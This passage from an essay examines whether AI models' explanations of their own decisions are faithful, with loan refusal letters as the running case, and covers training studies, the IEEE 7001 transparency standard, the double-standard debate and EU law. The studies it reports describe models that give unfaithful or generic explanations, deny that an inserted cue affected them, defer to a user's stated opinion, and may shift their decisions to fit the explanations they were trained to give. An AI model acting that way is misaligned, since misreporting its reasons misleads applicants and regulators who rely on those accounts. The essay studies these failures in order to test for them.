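The two figures are not on the same scale, because the 2 points are a gain in plain accuracy. The researchers also made the ordinary questions difficult by choosing ones on which the second model disagreed with the first, and they trained separate models for the two tests. The figures therefore don't show that a model trained on cues improved by only 2 points elsewhere. The researchers' remark that they saw no transfer between the two kinds of question is better evidence. Even the small gain was not always due to the reasoning, since on two of the four datasets in the main experiment,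 the models' answers had become easier to predict without it.

Results for one kind of cue may not carry over to another. In one experiment, training with cues in favour of an answer raised the score for such cues from 34% to 72%. The score for cues against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%.

Training on varied cases seems to carry over better to new ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of many different edits to real conversations, then tested them on hints not included in the training. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its verdict on a dispute would change if the user's opinion were removed. Afterwards, it correctly predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion changed the verdict, and wrongly predicted one in 9% of the other cases. A much larger model improved less,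 from recognising none of the real changes to recognising 11%.

The same study trained models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to those in a refusal letter. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. The training would have passed a test that used only weak predictors.

### Training that teaches the test

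In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues compared two ways of training models to explain themselves. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. Some models learned to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these reports and the truth rose from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when asked to explain their answers, the same models still gave generic reasons or denied that the word mattered.

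Other models learned by reinforcement and were rewarded for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. This worked much better for explanations, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.66 on familiar kinds of question and up to 0.69 on a dataset left out of training. However, models trained on one kind of insertion did poorly on the other. The highest correlation in those tests was 0.18, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on random words and tested on users' opinions.

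Another problem is that the researchers recorded which insertions changed each model's answers before training and didn't update the record as the model changed. A model might therefore score better partly because its decisions had shifted to fit the explanations it was learning to give. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't measure how far the decisions moved or whether the models became worse at the tasks. Zeng and colleagues found that updating the record made no significant difference in a similar kind of training, which gives some reassurance. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a penalty for changing ordinary behaviour, applied to only 1% of the training samples, kept that behaviour almost the same.

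Training also affected the length of explanations. In Cheah and colleagues' study, explanations became shorter, especially when they said that the insertion had not mattered. A short explanation is less likely to name a false cause, so it can score well and still omit context that a reader needs. In Hase and Potts's study, reinforcement alone lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while training on rewritten reasoning left the length about the same.

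If a bank trained its model on the four details in the protocol, its letters might be faithful about those four but omit others, such as the applicant's name. The regulator should therefore keep some of the test details secret. Hase and Potts did something similar by using six cues for training and another six only for testing.

More faithful explanations don't necessarily come with better decisions. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. The model says it was wrong if the prompt omits this opinion. When the opinion is included, the model says it wasn't wrong, both before and after training. Before training, it justified this answer by calling the offence minor. Afterwards, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust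 its answer to match the user's view, so a reader could see that it was deferring to the user.

### Standards that grade transparency

The engineering association IEEE has a standard that grades how transparent an autonomous system is to different people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers software such as chatbots and loan systems as well as robots. It has levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, the levels for two of these audiences are roughly as follows:

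| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
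| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users need not, so a designer may provide the interactive guide without the manual. The final version is IEEE 7001-2021. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the standard's five levels for each audience as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. The article also says that investigators need more than a record of events, because data from driverless cars had shown them what went wrong but not why.

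Winfield and colleagues apply the draft standard to an imaginary talking teddy bear. It reaches level 2 for users because it has an online visual guide, but for the public it reaches only level 1, by announcing that it is a robot. It reaches level 2 for the other three audiences. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for even one audience, so they say it would be misleading to call a system compliant without listing all its levels. Listing every level is sensible because a good manual doesn't help someone investigating an accident.

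The assessor decides whether each feature is present. The draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision, so a false explanation shouldn't count. But the levels don't measure how often a system's answers are true. A robot that always answered "why did you just do that?" with a plausible but made-up explanation might reach level 3 unless the assessor checked its answers against known causes.

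This gap matters more now than in 2021, when Winfield and colleagues considered the "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Any chatbot can now answer both questions fluently, so the functions are easy to provide, but the answers may not be true. An assessor could test the "what if" function directly by asking the system what it would do in some situation, creating that situation, and comparing the system's behavior with its answer.

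The draft requires little explanation of why a system learned what it did, although at the higher levels certifiers may need details of the training data. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people trust a system too much, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

Developers using Sokol and Flach's checklist describe what an explanation method does, how people use it, how understandable its explanations are, how much they reveal about the model or its training data, and how the method has been validated. The checklist has no pass mark, but a bank could use it to publish a table like the one above. Sokol and Flach also want developers to make clear whether their claims concern the method in theory or the software they built, since a method can lose some of its good properties when it is implemented.

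### Is it a double standard?

A bank might object that nobody tests its loan officers this way. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that the standard for machines is unrealistically high, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three lines:

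1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

People often give reasons after the fact that don't match how they decided, and many of their decisions rest on hunches, which supports premise 1. The studies with the stockings and the switched photographs are good evidence of this. But people can describe some of their choices well, and an untrained model may do worse than they do, so premise 1 is not true of every system and every question.

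Hill disagrees with premise 2. In Hill's view, people's hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and safe in certain respects. They would not lead people to turn the universe into paper clips, as some writers fear a powerful AI system with a badly chosen goal might do. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, so one system's behavior is a poor guide to the next's. Hill applies the same argument to discrimination. People will go on being prejudiced in fairly predictable ways, while an AI system might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

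This is a good reason not to treat "no worse than a person" as enough for every system, but a weaker reason to demand more of every machine. Hill's own test is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden process is. A credit formula that adds up 12 factors is more stable than any loan officer, and under this test it would face a lower standard than a large language model. Human prejudice is also unsafe for the people it affects.

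Other philosophers reply to Zerilli and colleagues with an argument of their own:

1. People should make important decisions, and build the systems that make them, as transparently as they can at a reasonable cost.
2. Engineers can often examine and change a machine's design in ways that nobody can examine or change a brain.
3. So machines should, by default, meet a higher standard.

Zerilli and colleagues accept something close to premise 1 but disagree about how much explanation is enough. They think we can usually explain a machine's decision well enough the way we explain a person's, by what it took to be true and what it was trying to do. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, which killed 189 people, suggests otherwise. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. We could say that the system "believed"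 the nose was too high and acted to correct it. That explanation is true but omits the design fault, which was relying so heavily on one sensor.

For some systems, there may be no ordinary reason to give for a decision. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a combination of pixel values that people have no word for. Anyone who explained its decision by saying "It saw four legs" would then be making up a justification.

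Premise 2 of the reply is less secure for large language models, because even engineers can't read a model's reasons from its weights. But an auditor can still rerun an application through the model with one detail changed, which isn't possible with a loan officer. The premise holds in this form for almost any model, and that is enough to justify asking for more evidence about machines than about people.

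People can't explain themselves completely, so the double-standard argument is a sound objection to demanding that machines do. It is not a sound objection to requiring tests that are easy to run on a machine but impossible to run on a loan officer.

### What European law asks for

European law already requires more than a plausible reason. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In the Austrian phone-contract case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice interpreted this to mean that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful as well as intelligible. A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

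Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so a bank would need to check which date applies to it.

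Neither law sets a score that an explanation must reach. A bank could meet the clarity requirement without knowing how often its letters were true.

### Matching the requirement to the decision

Winfield and colleagues suggest choosing levels of transparency by assessing what harm a system could do. In their example, a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals writes down which levels the robot needs and why it doesn't need the higher ones. The robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn, so its log need not include reasons for its decisions. Having to justify omissions makes it harder to leave something out by oversight.

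A bank could set different requirements for each audience. Rejected loan applicants need a true reason and, where possible, a change that would alter the decision. The regulator needs results for each detail, including details the bank didn't know would be in the test. If the regulator suspects that the model learned the prejudices of the bank's loan officers, it also needs the training records. A film recommender probably needs none of this.

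More explanation is not always better. Zeng and colleagues point out that a model's account of why it refused a harmful request can help an attacker write one it will accept. They also warn that an unreliable self-report can be worse than none.

No study establishes what share of causes a letter must name to be good enough. A bank could start by testing its loan officers on some of the same invented applications and requiring the model to do at least as well. For factors that should never affect a loan, such as an applicant's ethnicity, matching the officers is too low a standard, and the regulator should test the decisions directly instead of relying on the letters.

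If the letters fail the test, the bank can still give applicants a reason by rerunning the model to find a counterfactual like the one about £45,000. This method doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe itself.
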